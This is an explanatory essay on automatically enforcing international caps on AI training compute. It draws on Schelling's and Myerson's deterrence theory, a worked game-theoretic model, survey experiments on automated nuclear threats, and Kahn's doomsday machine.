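# Automated enforcement of state commitments and the doomsday-machine problem

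## Why broken agreements between states often go unpunished

Under automated enforcement, a state that breaks an agreement with other states incurs a penalty unless someone acts to stop it. This is meant to make the threat of punishment believable even though governments might prefer to overlook a breach once it has happened. The extreme case is the doomsday machine, a device that automatically responds to a specified act with ruinous destruction and cannot be called off. Strategists developed the idea for nuclear weapons. Some proposals to limit the development of artificial intelligence (AI) now include a milder version, in which the penalty is trade sanctions or a shutdown of the violator's AI chips.

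### A breach, and what it costs to punish

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete draft treaty to stop the building of AI that far surpasses humans. The draft prohibits any training run above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are elementary calculations such as multiplications. No state has signed it. Suppose, though, that it is in force and a whistleblower proves that a member state has secretly trained a model with three times the permitted number of operations. Suppose too that this state's factories make high-bandwidth memory, a component of the most advanced AI chips. Only three firms in the world produce this memory, according to *How to Catch a GPU*, a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026).

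The other members can impose sanctions, but doing so hurts their own chip supply, loses their exporters customers, and may lead the violator to retaliate. Sanctions also cannot undo the training of the forbidden model, which already exists.

Within a country, the injured party could go to court and the police would back the judgment, but states have much less to fall back on. The International Court of Justice hears a dispute only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. The UN Security Council can order sanctions, but any of its five permanent members, which include the United States and China, can veto them. Under the draft treaty, the complaint goes to an Executive Council, which acts by consensus and at the start has only the United States and China as members. If the Council finds a violation, it may demand extra monitoring or the surrender of hardware, call for sanctions,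 or recommend stronger measures, but it is not required to do any of these. On a plain reading of the text, the Council cannot find the United States or China in violation unless the accused country votes for the finding.

The remaining option is action by individual governments. Under the draft, any member with credible evidence of a breach aimed at superintelligence may take "Protective Actions", up to sabotage and military strikes on data centres, which the Council reviews afterwards. Enforcement therefore depends on whether some government decides at the time that acting is worth the consequences.

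States often don't punish a broken agreement, even when they have threatened to. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, a set of university lecture notes, points out that a promise burdens its maker when it succeeds, whereas a threat does so when it fails. A government whose threat of sanctions was ignored is left with an expensive obligation after the breach it meant to prevent has already happened.

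Suppose a violator gains 3 units from a breach and loses 10 if it is punished. If the other states have a 60% chance of detecting the breach, they must follow through half the time just to cancel the gain (0.6 × 0.5 × 10 = 3). But if punishing the violator would lose them 2 units and gain them only 1, they will not do it. The violator can work this out too, so it does not find the threat credible. It puts the chance of follow-through near zero and goes ahead. Raising the penalty from 10 to 100 does not help, because the violator still multiplies it by a probability near zero, and a harsher sanction usually harms the enforcers more as well.

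This sum leaves out the future. A government that lets one breach pass encourages others, so the benefit of punishing may be larger than 1. States do sometimes punish breaches. Scher and colleagues cite the UN sanctions on Iran over its nuclear programme and the bombing of Iraq in 1998 after it failed to comply with weapons inspectors. But both targets were far weaker than the states that punished them, which would not be true of the United States or China if either broke an AI agreement.

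Scher and colleagues also reply that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, so leaders who understood the danger would act in their own interest. This is persuasive for a breach that is visibly about to end in catastrophe, but less so for the breach in the example, because the drafters deliberately set their limit low to leave a margin of safety. Three times 10^24 FLOP is about what went into DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the front of the field in August 2025 and has not caused a catastrophe. A leader who must explain a shortage of memory chips could fairly ask what harm this particular run did.

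Slantchev describes what strategists call salami tactics, in which a state takes steps so small that none of them seems worth the threatened response. The draft treaty guards against this with a clause that counts any unauthorised development beyond the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. The clause settles the legal question, but a president could still doubt that a small violation is really such an attempt.

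### Deterring, compelling, punishing, denying

Deterrence uses a threat to keep a state from starting something, while compellence uses one to make it stop or undo what it has started. Slantchev identifies timing as the main practical difference. A deterrent threat can stand for decades, but a compellent threat needs a deadline, because otherwise the target stalls. An AI agreement would need both kinds of threat. Threatening sanctions before the violator switches on its chips is deterrence. Once the chips are running, demanding that the violator halt the run and hand over the hardware is compellence, and the deadline is the end of the run, when it is too late to halt it.

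States can also deter a breach by punishment or denial. Punishment, such as a trade embargo, might make the violator lose more than it gains, while denial makes the breach fail, for instance by cutting power to the cluster before the violator finishes. Scher and colleagues want AI chips gathered into known buildings partly so that other states could disable them more easily and a would-be violator would know it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) likens denial to an employer withholding tax before paying wages, and punishment to the state pursuing unpaid tax later.

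Denial is a more credible threat than punishment because enforcers benefit directly from stopping a dangerous training run. But if stopping it means attacking a data centre inside a nuclear-armed state, the risks may still outweigh the benefit, as they can with punishment. Avoiding such an attack is a large part of the appeal of building the means of denial into the chips in advance.

### What an AI cap measures

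An AI cap is an agreed limit on AI development, and most proposals state it in computing power. Some limit the total operations in a training run, measured in FLOP. Others limit the speed of a cluster of chips, measured in FLOP per second. Speed multiplied by time gives the total, so the two kinds of limit support each other. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10^25 FLOP and 10^20 FLOP per second as typical figures. A cluster running at that speed would reach that total in about 28 hours.

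The draft treaty combines both. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and anything larger is illegal. Nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. (The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost around $500,000 in 2025.) A cluster this small is tolerable because it is slow. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

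Proposed AI agreements measure compute rather than what a model can do, mainly because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and a cap that applies only after training comes too late. Compute can be counted in advance, it depends on physical chips from a handful of suppliers, and models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the proposals and found suggested international thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. That spread suggests that nobody knows much about where the danger begins. There is also no agreement on whether to count the operations spent on improving a model after its initial training, and a state accused of a violation could exploit that ambiguity.

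Compute thresholds also become outdated. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year as methods improve. At that rate, what takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and an unchanged cap would permit what its drafters meant to forbid. Their draft therefore also restricts research into better methods and lets officials revise the thresholds. This is a problem for automated enforcement, because a machine will keep enforcing the last threshold it was given.

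### From rule to release

Any system for enforcing an agreement needs a rule, a way to detect breaches, a way to decide that a breach has occurred, a penalty, and a way to release the violator from the penalty. Koopmanschap and Barten use three parts (rules, an enforcing institution and technical mechanisms), as do Al Ramiah and colleagues (governance, enforcement and verification). The five-part division is useful because it separates the penalty from the decision, which is the step governments are afraid to take.

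It is easy to forget to set conditions for lifting sanctions, but a violator that expects the sanctions to continue whatever it does has no reason to give in. The draft treaty therefore requires a state that takes Protective Actions to announce the conditions under which it will stop.

People can do the work at every link, or machines and standing procedures can take over some or all of it:

| Link | Left to people | Automated in part | Fully automated |
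|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Negotiators set and revise the limit | An official changes the limit at once, and the change lapses after 30 days without approval | A formula lowers the limit as models do more with less compute |
| Detection | Inspectors, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers look for breaches | Cameras and power meters alert inspectors | Chips count their own operations and report them |
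| Decision | A council votes | A finding stands unless a council objects in time | Any reading above the limit counts as a breach |
| Penalty | Each government imposes its own sanctions | Sanctions already written into law start on a signal | Chips stop working |
| Release | A council certifies that the breach has ended | The penalty lapses on a fixed date unless a council renews it | Chips restart when the reading falls |

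Slantchev gives the countervailing duty as an example of an automatic penalty already in use. Many countries impose this tariff in response to another country's export subsidies. The penalty follows from a standing procedure, but officials first investigate whether the subsidy exists.

Automating detection alone does little for credibility. In the opening example, the evidence was already conclusive, but the other states preferred not to punish the breach. Better sensors would only have given them firmer proof. To change the violator's calculation, the decision to punish has to be automated too. A trigger combines sensors with a rule to determine that a breach has occurred and start the penalty.

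Speed is another argument for an automatic trigger. Under the draft treaty, an accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it. Scaling up the drafters' estimate for 16 chips implies that a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would pass the prohibited total in a little over one day.

### Who can stop the penalty

Where a trigger exists, much depends on what happens if humans do nothing. If a human must approve the penalty, inaction lets the violator go unpunished. If a human can only stop it, a power known as an override, the penalty takes effect unless they do so. If no human is involved, the penalty takes effect automatically.

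Changing the default can matter more than the machinery that enforces the penalty. In the two-member Council described earlier, a violator can veto any penalty that requires the Council's agreement. If the penalty instead continues unless the Council agrees to stop it, the accuser alone can keep it in place. This prevents deadlock, but it also lets an accuser acting on a false alarm or in bad faith keep an innocent state under sanctions.

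An override also needs time to work. If chips shut down within a minute and the Council takes five days to meet, the override has little practical effect. The economist Thomas Schelling made famous the remedy of removing the override altogether, since a government that cannot relent is not tempted to. Slantchev considers such a commitment perfectly credible, but incredibly dangerous if there is even a tiny chance of error.

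### How things stand in late 2026

No international agreement in force caps AI training, so there is no automatic penalty for exceeding such a cap. The compute thresholds that have become law are weaker than caps. Under the European Union's AI Act, for example, a developer may train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, but the model then counts as posing systemic risk.

At the White House in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, whose countries are the two leading AI powers, agreed to a dialogue on AI and, according to the American account, a channel for reporting incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classifies these as confidence-building measures, without verification or enforcement. It finds little interest in arms control among the great powers after New START, the last US–Russian nuclear treaty, expired in February.

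In November the two presidents met again in Shenzhen and, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions that involve AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding appears in no written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The agreement is therefore an oral rule with none of the later steps in the chain.

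Wider talks have done no better. On 21 November, a UN conference in Geneva on autonomous weapons postponed the question of an accord until 2028. AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that the forum decides by consensus, so any one country can block a deal.

The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips, and tightened the restrictions on 16 November. These restrictions are a kind of denial, but Washington imposes them alone, and China has not broken an AI cap, so it cannot get them lifted by returning to compliance. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Salib and Simon Goldstein propose that Washington use the threat of throttling to obtain a mutual agreement on the pace of AI development. That is compellence, because it aims to create a cap rather than enforce an existing one. Trump has said he opposes any "globalist regulation" of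 AI.

All stronger measures have only been proposed. Of the eight detailed proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include on-site inspectors, four include kill-switches, and three include chips that need a renewable licence to keep running. The kill-switch count may be a little low, because it leaves out Al Ramiah and colleagues, who also suggest hardware that could automatically shut down an oversized cluster. They add that such mechanisms, which require changes to the chips themselves, are among the least ready for use.

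## How giving up the choice makes a threat believable

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Thomas Schelling (1960) explained why a government might gain by giving up the power to relent. He applied the same logic to bargaining in settings from wage talks to nuclear crises. His argument rests on the paradox that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

One of his examples is the sale of a house, in which the buyer gains by making some of his own options worse. The buyer would pay up to $20,000, and the seller knows it. The buyer announces that he will go no higher than $16,000, but anyone can say that, so he also makes a legally binding bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. The seller can see this, so he sells at $16,000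 if he prefers that to keeping the house.

Schelling also noted that the seller can go to the third person, point out that the bet will pay nothing if the house sells for $16,000, and offer a small sum to cancel it. If somebody has the power to cancel a commitment, the bargaining moves to that person. A treaty penalty that a council could waive would have the same weakness, because the violator would press the council to waive it.

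The same reasoning applies to threats of punishment. A threat has to be carried out only if it fails to deter. Even someone who does not want to punish therefore has a reason to bind himself in advance, because a more certain penalty makes a breach, and therefore the punishment, less likely.

### Burned bridges, tripwires and delegates

Schelling (1966), in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his book *Arms and Influence*, described how governments and armies have bound themselves in practice. An army with a bridge behind it may retreat when the enemy advances, and an enemy who expects this will advance. Once the army has burned the bridge, it has to stand and fight, and the enemy must decide whether he wants a battle. Schelling wrote that the enemy then has the "last clear chance" to avoid the battle, a term he borrowed from accident law.

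Chiang Kai-shek, the leader of the Chinese Nationalists, did something similar in the 1950s when he moved many of his best troops to Quemoy, an island just off the Communist mainland. The troops could hardly have left under fire, so he would have had to fight if the Communists attacked. Although the United States had never been sure that the island was worth a war, it would have had little choice but to help him.

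The best-known example of this tactic comes from the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. One driver throws his steering wheel out of the car so that he can't swerve. He wins if the other driver sees him do it and hasn't just thrown out his own wheel. In *Delegating Destruction*, the political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) credit this example to Schelling's 1966 book.

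This method always carries the risk that both sides will commit themselves at once. Schelling mentions Japanese railway strikers who sat on the tracks at more than 300 stations, leaving it to the engineers to stop. He suggests that an engineer could respond by setting his train to a slow speed and jumping off. The strikers could prevent this by locking themselves to the rails and throwing away the key, but only if the engineer learned of it before he jumped.

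A tripwire is a force too small to win but stationed where an attacker cannot avoid it. The Western garrison in Berlin had about 12,000 soldiers, 7,000 of them American, deep inside East Germany. They could not have beaten the Soviet army, but according to *The Art of Commitment*, they could die in a way that would have made it impossible for Washington to let the matter drop. Schelling considered West Berlin one of the most impregnable military outposts of modern times.

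Berlin also shows how a loophole weakens a commitment. Western troops physically occupied the western sectors, so their governments could hardly avoid defending them. The Western commitment to the city as a whole was vaguer. When the Wall went up in 1961, those governments read their obligation as not requiring force, and Schelling suspected that the Soviets had counted on this. In his earlier book, he had recommended tying a threat to acts that everyone can see and leaving as little as possible to judgement, even if that meant drawing some arbitrary lines. An AI cap is one such line. A training run just above 10^24 operations is hardly more dangerous than one just below, but an inspector can tell them apart.

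A government can also hand the decision to someone who does not share its reluctance. A firm that passes its unpaid bills to a collection agency no longer has to listen to its debtors' pleas. Some strategists in the 1950s wanted to give European governments nuclear weapons because they thought those governments would be more resolute than the United States in some crises.

Standing orders can also make a threat believable by taking the choice away from the government. A Norwegian directive of 1949 told officers to mobilise after an armed attack whether or not the government gave the order, and to treat any government order to stop as false. Swiss soldiers carried a similar instruction from 1940. *The Art of Commitment* says the purpose was apparently discipline and morale, but Schelling thought that such orders might also help to deter an invader, and warned that they could be dangerous.

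A state can delegate enforcement more fully to a machine than to any officer, because a machine has no interests that anyone could appeal to. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that a computer does not take into account how much harm a penalty will do unless it is programmed to.

Announcing an automatic response is much easier than building one. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the United States sent tanks into Berlin, "our rockets will fly automatically", and his colleagues repeated the last word in chorus. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, President Kennedy announced that a nuclear missile launched from Cuba against any nation in the Western hemisphere would require a full retaliatory response against the Soviet Union. Schelling thought this probably clashed with Kennedy's own policy of proportionate response. He did not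 find the threat wholly incredible, since a government might do on impulse what it would reject after reflection. But he doubted that the United States should rely on performances like Khrushchev's for deterrence. A violator of an AI cap would have equally good reason to ask for evidence that the machinery for an automatic response existed.

### Leaving something to chance

Some penalties are so ruinous that nobody believes a government would order them, and a government might not dare to automate them either. Schelling proposed threatening a risk of disaster instead. If one of two men in a rowing boat threatens to drown them both unless the other rows, the other will not believe him. He becomes much more persuasive if he starts rocking the boat, because it may then tip over whether he wants it to or not.

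He imagined a pure version of this threat, a black box with a roulette wheel inside. Its owner starts it and tells the Russians that the wheel will spin once a day, with a known chance each time of setting off total war. The owner shows them that he cannot stop it until they meet his demands. He never has to decide to go to war, a decision nobody would believe he could make. Each day of delay adds a little to the risk, and the Russians can end it by complying.

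Chance adds credibility only when the outcome is partly outside the threatener's control. A threatener who merely announces that he "may" retaliate keeps the choice and admits that he may not, so the target will guess which he would prefer. Schelling believed that real crises are partly outside governments' control even without a box, since false alarms, delegated authority and muddled decisions can lead two governments into a war that neither wants. He compared the brink of war to a slope that grows steeper and more slippery, where a person may fall despite his best efforts and drag his adversary with him.

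The risk has to be small, because if the box were sure to explode on the first day, its owner might die before the Russians had time to comply. In Schelling's formal models of such threats, the best choice is likewise the lowest probability of disaster that still deters.

### A promise to those who comply

A threat to punish a breach does not deter a target that expects punishment anyway. The economist Roger Myerson (2018) writes in *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence* that the deterrent value of a threat is proportional to the probability of punishment after a provocation minus the probability of punishment without one. A state that would punish with 90% probability after a breach and 80% without one gives others very little reason to comply, even if it looks fearsome.

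An enforcer needs a reputation for restraint as well as for resolve. The Greek soldier and historian Xenophon, for example, placed his men with their backs to a ravine to deter an attack, but when he had to charge an occupied hill, he left the defenders a way to escape. Clear conditions for lifting sanctions also give the other side a way out.

Myerson thinks weak countries have more trouble proving their resolve, because others doubt they would risk a fight, while the strongest countries have more trouble proving their restraint. Between the United States and China, both resolve and restraint would be in doubt. Neither country could punish the other without hurting itself, and China, which already faces American chip restrictions, might wonder what it would gain by obeying a cap.

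An accurate automatic penalty would provide some restraint, since it would rarely punish a state that complied. But its owner could still impose other sanctions by hand, and a target that expected them would give less weight to that restraint.

Myerson disagrees with Schelling about how to write the trigger. Schelling wanted sharp lines and no discretion. Myerson warns that no finite number of words can describe exactly what a government wants to prevent, so a target may find a way to comply with the stated condition and still do the damage. He would rather state general principles and let a sympathetic international audience interpret them.

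An AI cap has a different weakness depending on whether its trigger is a number or a judgment. A trigger set at 10^24 operations would not fire against a state that used better methods to build a system with 9 × 10^23 operations that was just as dangerous as one above the limit. A trigger that depended on whether a model was "dangerous" would need a judge, whom the violator could delay, lobby or intimidate.

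A graduated penalty might ease the conflict. Myerson suggests a range of responses that change in proportion to the target's behaviour. Schelling likewise advised breaking a large threat into a series of small ones. A donor's threat to end all foreign aid over one misused grant may sound implausible, but the donor can credibly threaten to cut a little for each misuse, and the first few cuts make the later ones easier to believe. A penalty that grew with the size of the excess would be no harder to automate than a fixed one. It would also discourage salami tactics, since even the first small excess would be penalised.

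### The argument in numbers

In a small game that combines these ideas, the violator decides whether to exceed an AI cap. If it does, the enforcer decides whether to punish it. Exceeding the cap raises the violator's payoff by g = 4 and lowers the enforcer's by d = 2. Punishment lowers the violator's payoff by p = 10 and the enforcer's by c = 3.

| What happens | Violator's result | Enforcer's result |
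|---|---|---|
| No breach | 0 | 0 |
| Breach, no penalty | 4 | −2 |
| Breach, then penalty | 4 − 10 = −6 | −2 − 3 = −5 |

Game theorists solve a game like this backwards, from the last decision to the first. After a breach, the enforcer gets −5 if it punishes and −2 if it doesn't, so it chooses not to punish. The violator foresees this and cheats, because cheating gets it 4 and complying gets it 0.

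Suppose now that the enforcer first installs a device that neither state can switch off. After a breach the device imposes the penalty with probability q = 0.9. It also fires with probability f = 0.05 when there has been no breach, which is a false alarm. The violator's average results become:

- if it breaches: g − qp = 4 − 0.9 × 10 = −5
- if it complies: −fp = −0.05 × 10 = −0.5

Complying is better whenever −fp is greater than g − qp. Rearranged, the device deters when

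(q − f)p > g.

Here 0.85 × 10 = 8.5, which is well above 4, so the violator complies. The term in brackets is Myerson's difference. False alarms reduce it, so they weaken deterrence as well as hurting the innocent. If f rose to 0.6, the left side would fall to 3 and the violator would cheat, even though the device still punished nine breaches in ten, because complying would no longer reduce the risk of punishment enough.

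The enforcer has a calculation of its own. With the device in place and the violator complying, it loses only the cost of false alarms, which averages fc = 0.05 × 3 = 0.15. Without the device it suffers the breach and loses 2. So the device pays the enforcer when

fc < d.

The violator has no reason to welcome the device, which lowers its payoff from 4 to −0.5. A mutual cap is different because each state is both a possible violator and an enforcer. If neither can deter the other and both cheat, each gains g from its own breach and loses d from the other's. If both have devices, each loses an average of f(p + c) to false alarms. Both states benefit from the devices only if d − g is greater than f(p + c).

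With the numbers above, the arrangement fails, because a state gains more from a breach than the other side loses, and both states do better with no cap at all. If d were 6, the arrangement would pass easily (2 against 0.65). Much of the argument over AI treaties is about the sizes of the gain g and the harm d. Governments put d high if they see advanced AI mainly as a danger to everyone, and g high if they see it mainly as a prize.

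### When the penalty ruins the enforcer too

If the enforcer's loss from a penalty rises from 3 to 1,000 and nothing else changes, the device benefits the enforcer only when f × 1,000 is less than 2. That means f must be below 0.002, or one false alarm in 500. At the old rate of 0.05, the enforcer would lose 50 on average to avoid a harm of 2. This is the difficulty with what the strategist Herman Kahn called a doomsday machine. A harsher penalty for the violator does not relax the limit, because p does not appear in it.

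The risk of a false firing grows over time. If each round lasts a year, a device with f = 0.002 has about a 6% chance of at least one false firing in 30 years.

Schelling's use of chance could solve this problem, at least in theory. Suppose that the violator also loses 1,000 if the penalty is carried out, and that a lottery after every alarm triggers the penalty only one time in 200. Then q falls from 0.9 to 0.0045, and f from 0.05 to 0.00025. The penalty is so large that even this slight chance of it still deters, because (0.0045 − 0.00025) × 1,000 = 4.25, which is just above 4. The enforcer's average loss from false alarms falls to 0.25, well below 2.

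In Schelling's model, lowering the probability of a penalty has much the same effect as shrinking the penalty itself. The lottery above is equivalent to a penalty of 5 imposed after every alarm. Randomness is therefore useful mainly to someone whose only available penalty is too large. A government can make a tariff or a chip shutdown as small as it likes, so it has little need to threaten a chance of a huge one.

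### What the game assumes

The game assumes that both states know all the numbers and that the violator believes the device is real and switched on. It also assumes that nobody can disable the device, deceive its sensors or bargain it away after a breach. Bargaining is a serious possibility because, as Schelling noted, both sides have an interest in undoing the commitment once a threat has failed, although they may disagree about how. An override gives them an easy way to do so.

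The enforcer must also install the device before the violator acts. Schelling thought the best defence against a threat was to carry out the forbidden act before anyone made the threat. A state that expected new AI chips to contain a shutdown mechanism could stock up on old ones and start its training run early.

The game also leaves out future interactions. If punishing one breach deterred later ones, and preventing those were worth more than 3 to the enforcer, it would punish without any device. Myerson thinks this kind of reputation may be the main support for threats and promises between states. A device is most useful where reputation is too weak to make a threat believable.

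Finally, the calculation treats a one-in-500 chance of losing 1,000 as equal to a certain loss of 2. A government might reasonably reject that equivalence when the 1,000 represents its own destruction.

### Violators who cannot be deterred

Some states might exceed the cap whatever the threatened penalty. Schelling contrasted burglars who steal for money, whom a high enough chance of prison will deter, with burglars who steal for fun. He also listed more ordinary reasons why threats fail. The threatener may have misjudged what the target wants, the target may not have received the message, or it may already have committed itself or lost the ability to comply. Under an AI cap, a government might value a lead in AI at more than the 8.5 units the device can take away, or it might have no control over a company doing the training.

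When such a violator appears, the enforcer suffers the breach and then usually the penalty as well. Let u be the chance of facing one. The device then pays the enforcer only if

(1 − u)(d − fc) > uqc.

The left side is the loss the enforcer avoids when deterrence works, and the right side is the loss it takes from imposing the penalty when deterrence fails. With the original loss of 3 from imposing the penalty, the device is worth having as long as u is below about 41%, so it can be worthwhile even if the enforcer is wrong about the other side fairly often.

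With a loss of 1,000, even a perfect trigger with no false alarms is worth building only if u is below about 1 in 450. Better sensors cannot remove this part of the doomsday problem. The builder has to be almost certain how everyone the machine threatens will respond, including leaders who have not yet come to power.

### A test on British citizens and MPs

Schelling's argument is mostly deduction and anecdote, and no government has openly used an automatic nuclear threat in a way that would allow a proper test. Schwartz and Horowitz ran survey experiments instead, published in *International Organization* in January 2026.

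The respondents read a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in the United Kingdom and elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version, he would make the final decision himself. In the other, Russian AI systems would launch automatically if early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the order, and in the automated version they also confirm that the system is on.

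The researchers ran the experiment on two samples of the British public and then on 117 Members of Parliament. Each citizen read one version. There were too few MPs to split into groups, so each MP read both versions in random order. The table shows the effect of the automated threat compared with the ordinary one.

| Sample | Belief that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line | Willingness to cross the line | Belief that Russia would use one by mistake |
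|---|---|---|---|
| 800 citizens, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher | Lower (20% strongly opposed crossing, against 10.9%) | Over 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 citizens, February 2024 | Higher | Lower, but not statistically significant | Higher |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No significant difference (about 39% in both versions) | About 9 points lower | No significant difference |

In the first survey, the automated version said that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz dropped that sentence from the later surveys, along with its counterpart in the ordinary version, because a real system might well have an override. This made the test harder, but the effect on citizens' belief remained.

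Even when the threat was automatic, between 42% and 47% of respondents in the first survey supported crossing Putin's line, depending on the version they read.

The citizens' answers support Schelling's claim that a threat becomes more credible when a machine will carry it out, but they fit less well with Myerson's rule. In the first survey, automation raised q, the expected chance of a nuclear strike after NATO crossed the line, by about 12 points. It raised f, the expected chance of a mistaken strike when NATO did not cross the line, by slightly more, so the gap between q and f did not grow.

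Respondents may nevertheless have become more cautious because they assumed that backing down would end the crisis and get the machine switched off. Fear of accidents would then be a reason to yield, as with Schelling's roulette box, which stops once the target complies. A trigger for an AI cap, by contrast, would stay on for as long as the agreement lasted, so a state that complied would still face the risk of false alarms.

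The MPs' answers are harder to explain, because they were less willing to defy the automated threat even though they did not think it made a strike more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two possible reasons. MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, and so more anxious to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought it easier to explain a retreat to voters if they could blame an unprecedented machine. The survey does not show which explanation is right. The sample was also small, and MPs who saw both versions side by side could have guessed what the researchers were comparing, although earlier work suggests that such designs can still give valid results.

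In the published paper, the automated nuclear threat did not provoke a significantly larger public backlash than the ordinary one, as measured by sense of threat, support for military spending and opposition to nuclear disarmament. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier draft of the study, did report such effects, but it compared the automated threat with a vague one that did not mention nuclear weapons. The backlash therefore seems to come from openly threatening nuclear war rather than from automating the threat.

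These results are weak evidence about sanctions and chip shutdowns. Schwartz and Horowitz say only that automated threats might also gain credibility outside the nuclear field, and leave the question to later research. A nuclear strike is sudden and irreversible, and dread of one may explain much of the respondents' caution. A government facing a tariff can stockpile, find other suppliers or wait to see how much it hurts. The respondents were also told that the system was on, whereas a potential violator would have to judge whether the sanctions law had exceptions or whether the shutdown mechanism worked.

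The MPs' possible need for an excuse may carry over better to an AI cap. A leader who wanted to stay under the cap despite pressure from generals or technology companies could say that the penalty was automatic and that there was nobody to negotiate with. That would be useful even if it did not change anyone's estimate of the chance of punishment. Researchers could test this by asking American and Chinese officials whether they would exceed a cap if sanctions started by default, and whether they would if the same sanctions needed a vote.

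## Doomsday machines in strategy, fiction and ethics

Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, described the doomsday machine in his book *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) in order to argue against it. Air Force Magazine reprinted a shortened version of the passage as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014). Kahn supposed that the United States could build, for perhaps $10 billion, a device whose only function was to destroy all human life. Engineers would bury it thousands of feet underground and link it to a computer connected to hundreds of sensors around the country. If five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States, the computer would set off the device.

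Kahn's book also lists six qualities that a deterrent should have, and the doomsday machine does well on most of them. Wohlstetter (2010) reproduces the list in *Herman Kahn*, a compendium of Kahn's writings on nuclear strategy.

| Quality | The doomsday machine |
|---|---|
| Frightening | Passes: it would kill everyone, including the leader who ordered the attack |
| Inexorable | Passes: nobody can stop it after the fifth explosion |
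| Persuasive | Passes if the enemy knows about it, because no president's nerve can fail |
| Cheap | Passes at Kahn's assumed price |
| Not prone to accident | Doubtful |
| Controllable | Fails |

Kahn credited the doomsday machine with "minimizing the probability of accidents or miscalculations", in a parenthesis that the magazine cut but that appears on Quotewise's *Herman Kahn* page. This makes some sense, since a machine with a threshold of five explosions would not respond to a single stray bomb, and an enemy who knew the threshold would take care. But the threshold gives no protection against a fault in the computer, and Kahn himself set coding errors aside as "an important technical consideration". In the game in the previous section, automating a penalty that lost the enforcer 1,000 units was worthwhile only if false alarms were rarer than one in 500. Automating a penalty that killed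 everyone would require a far lower rate.

Kahn's deciding objection to the doomsday machine was the lack of control. Any deterrent can fail, so its builder has to consider what happens if it does, and this one "kills too many people and kills them too automatically". Giving the button to a human would not have satisfied him, because he thought that neither the United States nor NATO would spend billions to give a few individuals the power to end the world. He objected to both the lack of human control and the size of the penalty, and an override would address only the first. The first objection also applies to a tariff or chip shutdown that starts automatically, but the second hardly does.

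Officials seem to have shared his view. Kahn wrote that most decision-makers would sooner accept a large risk of surprise attack, or come close to surrendering, than buy the machine. He had once worried that some colonel would hear of the idea and draw up a specification, but found that everyone rejected it. Wohlstetter records a milder case, in which Kahn asked people to choose between a nuclear force that no enemy could destroy but that carried a 1% risk of accidental war, and one that was safe from accidents but open to a clever attack. Most chose the second.

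### A criminal code for the Soviet Union

The original machine responds only to a nuclear attack. Kahn also imagined a "Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine", which is closer to a trigger for an AI cap because it responds to any act on a list of forbidden acts. In his scenario, Americans could stop thinking about defence once the United States had written a criminal code for the Soviet Union, supplied the computer with information about world affairs, and announced that any violation would cause the machine to blow up the world.

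Kahn pointed out that the Soviets would hurry to build a machine too. Each side would race to publish its code first, and the codes would almost certainly conflict, since the first paragraph of each would probably forbid the other side to build a doomsday machine. A treaty avoids this problem because both sides agree on one code before either switches anything on. But if Washington and Beijing each announced limits on the other's AI development, with automatic penalties, they could end up in the race Kahn described.

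Kahn also warned that a deterrent should not look too dangerous, even to the enemy. A government in constant fear of a doomsday machine may decide that war is better. He thought building one might be the most provocative thing a state could do short of attacking.

### Four machines in fiction

Stanley Kubrick took advice from Thomas Schelling while working on the script of *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), according to Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*. In the film, a deranged American general sends bombers to attack the Soviet Union. The Soviet ambassador then reveals that his country has a doomsday machine, which will go off if a bomb hits Soviet territory or if anyone tries to disarm it. His government had planned to announce it the following Monday. Dr. Strangelove, the president's adviser, protests that a secret machine deters nobody. One bomber gets through, and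 the machine goes off. (The Soviet Union later built a partly automatic system for nuclear retaliation, Perimeter, and kept that secret as well.)

Announcing the machine a week earlier might not have helped, though. The general acted without his government's knowledge, to save the world from a plot he had imagined. Publicity deters people who weigh consequences, and this general did not. Once he had acted, only a way to call off the machine could have saved anyone.

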